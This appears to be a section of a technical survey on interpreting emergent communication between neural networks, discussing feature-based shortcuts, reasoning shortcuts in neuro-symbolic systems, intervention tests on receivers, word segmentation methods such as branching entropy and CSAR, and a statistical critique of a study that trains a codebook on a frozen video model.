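Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that networks can succeed at a communication game without representing the intended content at all. They repeated an earlier game in which a sender and a receiver see the same two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and the sender picks one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two things, which should force the networks to communicate about beavers rather than one particular picture.

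The researchers measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the input and in each network's representations, then correlated these similarities. In successful runs of the easier game, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those in the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representations, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

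The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Networks trained on the easier game still chose correctly 95% of the time, and those trained on the harder game 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers swapped which input in a noise pair was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases. The sender seems to have compared the two inputs and sent a symbol meaning something like "the brighter one". Such a symbol doesn't name a particular object, because the same picture can be brighter than one picture and darker than another.

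A sender that sees only the target can't make such comparisons, so this strategy isn't available in many other games. Networks trained on the harder version were also right 83% of the time with different photographs of the same things, so they must have used something that such photographs share, though it could have been a typical texture. Each message was a single symbol, so the experiment can test what symbols mean but not how they combine.

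Natural photographs also make topsim hard to interpret. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, networks identified photographs of people, animals and round objects about 95% of the time, but topsim was close to zero. On drawings of two simple shapes, topsim was between 0.13 and 0.24, but accuracy was only 24% to 36%. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), which introduced the networks' architecture, had reported that topsim did not correlate with generalisation on natural images.

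A low topsim is weak evidence of a holistic code here, because topsim depends on which attributes people chose to label. A receiver can also use unlabelled features, such as the background, the texture or the camera angle. If the networks can communicate about new photographs, their messages must reflect some visual features, labelled or not.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review the same problem in systems whose symbols have names from the start. A neural network turns an image into concepts, and a fixed logical rule then derives the answer from them. Training usually checks only the answer. A "reasoning shortcut" occurs when the system gets the answer right but the concepts wrong.

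One of their examples is a system that adds two handwritten digits. Suppose it trains on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could get both right by reading every digit correctly, but it could also get them right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data would expose this shortcut, because the system would answer 8.

More data doesn't always help. In another example, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should, so no amount of training on this rule would correct the mistake. But if the rule changes so that the car may proceed in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians, the system could drive towards people it has classified as a red light.

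Researchers name the symbols in a learned code only after training, and success at the task doesn't establish what those symbols mean. If pedestrians and red lights call for the same response, a sender can use one symbol for both. A researcher who examined only scenes with red lights would translate that symbol as "red light". Marconato and colleagues list four things that determine whether a network can take a shortcut, meaning that it succeeds at the task using concepts with unintended meanings: the rule, the coverage of the training data, the mappings that the network can learn and the training objective. The first two also matter in communication games, where a task that treats two features differently gives the sender a reason to distinguish them.

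### Whether the receiver uses a symbol

Even if a symbol correlates perfectly with a feature, the receiver may not use it to identify that feature. Suppose we add to Code 1 a third symbol that repeats the colour. The first and third symbols then carry the same information, and every score based on mutual information treats them alike. But the receiver may read the colour from the third symbol alone and ignore the first.

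To find out, a researcher has to change the message and see which of the receiver's judgements fails. Kaszyński's zeroed positions and the shuffled positions in Chaabouni and colleagues' study were tests of this kind. There are three common ways to do it:

- **Replacing** a symbol with another one makes the most specific prediction. In Code 1, changing ac to bc should change the answer from "red triangle" to "green triangle".
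- **Zeroing** a position removes its information, but the receiver has usually never seen a blank there, so it may make mistakes simply because the input is unfamiliar.
- **Shuffling** one position across messages keeps every symbol as common as before, but it can create messages that the sender never uses.

The table shows how often a receiver that had learned each code perfectly would still identify each attribute if one position held a random symbol.

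| Code | Position 1 random: colour | Position 1 random: shape | Position 2 random: colour | Position 2 random: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Code 1 with colour repeated, receiver reads only the repeat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Code 2: holistic | 48% | 56% | 48% | 33% |
| Code 3: entangled but lawful | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In Code 1, disturbing one position reduces one judgement to chance and leaves the other intact, and disturbing the other position does the reverse. Both results are necessary because if only colour failed whichever position the researcher disturbed, colour might simply be the harder judgement.

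Changing one symbol at a time can't show that Code 3 has a rule, because each symbol affects both judgements. A better test for such a code is to use the suspected rule to write messages for held-out objects and check whether the receiver judges those objects correctly.

Changing messages also can't show whether a symbol means "yellow" or "bright" if the two always occur together. The researcher has to change the input as well, for example by keeping an object yellow while dimming the light. If the symbol changes, it does not simply mean "yellow". Bouchacourt and Baroni did a test of this kind when they swapped targets.

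The sender and receiver may also differ in how compositional they are. A sender could follow a regular code while its receiver memorised every training message as a whole. The sender would describe new combinations correctly, but the receiver would fail to decode them. Conversely, a receiver could process each position separately while its sender used arbitrary messages for some objects. Posdis, topsim and the other scores based only on messages don't measure what the receiver does with them.

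A researcher can separate the two by comparing the sender's messages for new combinations with the dictionary and by giving the receiver new messages written from that dictionary. This matters because two receivers got very different scores on the same messages in Auersperger and Pecina's experiment with a hand-designed code. The sender and receiver also don't have to represent the inputs identically. In Lazaridou and colleagues' successful image games, the similarities between objects in the sender's last visual layer correlated with those in the receiver's at between 0.62 and 0.85.

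### Finding units in the messages

Another approach is to look for words in the messages before asking what they mean. Ueda, Ishii and Miyao (2023), in *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme*, used a regularity that the linguist Zellig Harris described in 1955. Within a word, the letters so far often make the next one easy to predict, but many different letters can follow the end of a word. The uncertainty about the next symbol a after a string s is its branching entropy:

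BE(s) = −Σₐ p(a | s) log₂ p(a | s).

A point where this entropy rises is a likely word boundary. Suppose a code spells its three colours ab, cd and ef, and follows each with one of three shape words. After a, the next symbol is always b, so the entropy is 0. After ab, any of the three shape words can follow, so the entropy rises to 1.58 bits, which correctly marks the end of the colour word.

Nobody knows the true words of a learned code, so Ueda and colleagues used three indirect criteria to judge whether the segments were meaningful. Messages should have more boundaries when inputs have more attributes, the code should have more distinct segments when attributes have more values, and topsim should be higher when computed on segments than on single symbols. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023) report in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* that codes trained in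 the usual way met none of these criteria.

This is evidence against words of the kind that Harris described, but not against composition in general. In Code 1, the entropy is 1.58 bits both at the start of a message and after the first symbol. Each symbol is a word, but the method finds no boundary because the entropy never rises. The method relies on redundancy within words, which a compact code may not have.

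Ueda and Taniguchi attribute part of the problem to the training objective. The usual objective implicitly treats all possible messages as equally likely beforehand, which favours long messages because there are far more long strings than short ones. They instead have the receiver learn which messages to expect, and penalise the sender for departing from those expectations. With this change, the segments became more meaningful by their criteria. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* divides messages using byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges frequent pairs of neighbouring symbols into single units and makes it easier to control how finely the messages are divided.

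Neither method assigns meanings to the units. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* looks for units and meanings together with an algorithm called CSAR (Count, Select, Ablate, Repeat):

1. List every string of neighbouring symbols that occurs in the messages and every combination of features that occurs in the inputs.
2. Calculate the mutual information between the presence of each string and the presence of each combination of features.
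3. Add the pair with the highest value to the dictionary.
4. Remove that string and its meaning wherever they occur together, and repeat with what is left.

On artificial languages with known words, CSAR recovered units and their meanings much better than two standard translation algorithms. On English words, it found pieces such as "-ed" for the past tense but made a few errors, such as assigning the meaning "boy" to a final "s". In learned codes, the units often spanned several symbols, averaging 3.1 in a game with four attributes of four values each. Measures that treat each symbol as a word would miss such units.

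Some units also combined meanings that a person might express separately. In one game, "3, 6" meant "not grey" and "7, 7" meant "not blue", with no shared piece for "not". The code also had more synonyms than ambiguous units, which makes sense because ambiguity can lower the networks' score and synonyms usually don't.

CSAR can misclassify a compositional code as holistic. In Code 1, the letter a can mean red or circle depending on its position, so its presence carries only 0.38 bits about whether the object is red. The whole message aa carries 0.50 bits about whether the object is a red circle. CSAR would therefore select the nine whole messages and never reach the six dictionary entries. If colours and shapes had separate letters, each letter would carry 0.92 bits about its value, and CSAR would find the right entries. Extending the method to strings in particular positions, a possibility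 mentioned in the paper, would solve this problem.

ASRD groups messages by an attribute value, finds positions that hold the same symbol throughout a group, and discards those that are constant in every group. The researchers added derived features to the attributes, such as whether both shapes in a drawing are filled. These helped in interpreting one code for the drawings, in which seven of the ten positions never changed. The other three read 10-10-10 when one shape was a filled square and the other a filled circle. The messages did not convey how the shapes were arranged.

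The sender had a message for a feature that was not among the original attributes, and the algorithm could link the two only because the researchers had thought to add that feature. CSAR has the same limitation, since the experimenter supplies the meanings. Neither method would find "bright" in a code if the list contained only colours and shapes. ASRD also misses any rule with a single exception in its group, so it can fail to detect a regular code that contains synonyms.

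### Symbols from frozen models

Researchers have also attached discrete codes to trained networks to see what those networks represent. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, March 2026) did this with V-JEPA 2, a video model trained to predict its own internal representation of hidden parts of a video. Liu froze the model so that it could not adapt to the code, then trained a codebook of eight symbols on its internal vectors for 48 videos. Each video produced 1,568 symbols, one per small patch, and Liu used the most common as the symbol for the whole video.

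The study compared pairs of activities that differ in a physical feature: archery and bowling differ in grip, kite flying and the high jump in the shape of the main object, and marching and archery in the rhythm of the movement. The same symbol was the most common one in each of the five activities. It covered all the archery videos, about 90% of the bowling videos and about 70% of the marching videos.

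With about ten videos per activity, the first two contrasts each depend on a single video and the third on three. The symbol gives about 0.05 bits of information about the activity in the first two contrasts and 0.17 in the third, out of the 1 bit needed to tell two activities apart. (The paper's values, 0.036 and 0.117, are the same amounts in natural units, although it labels them as bits.)

Liu reports a p-value of 0.00012 for the first two contrasts and one below 10⁻¹⁰ for the third, but acknowledges that the tests treat observations from the same video as independent. A chi-squared test gives 0.00012 if each of 20 videos counts as 16 observations, one per sampled frame. If each video counts once, Fisher's exact test gives p = 1 for the first two contrasts and 0.21 for the third. The study therefore provides no good evidence that the symbols even vary with the activity. Liu also points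 out that the activities differ in other ways, since archery is outdoors and bowling indoors, so a real difference in symbols between them would not have shown that a symbol stood for grip.

The study shows that a small codebook can be trained on a frozen video model without all patches collapsing onto one symbol, since five of the eight symbols remained in use. It did not test whether the code is compositional, because reducing each video to one symbol leaves no parts to combine, and Liu did not examine how the patch symbols combined within a video.

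Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz (2025), in *Extracting Symbolic Sequences from Visual Representations via Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a network to describe the output of a frozen image model in sequences of up to eight symbols, then tested how well the symbols identified which of ten classes a picture belonged to. In one version, accuracy rose from 27.5% with one symbol to 43.9% with eight, which they interpret as a sign of composition. But an arbitrary code can show the same improvement. In Code 2, a reader can guess the colour correctly 56% of the time from the first symbol and every time from both.
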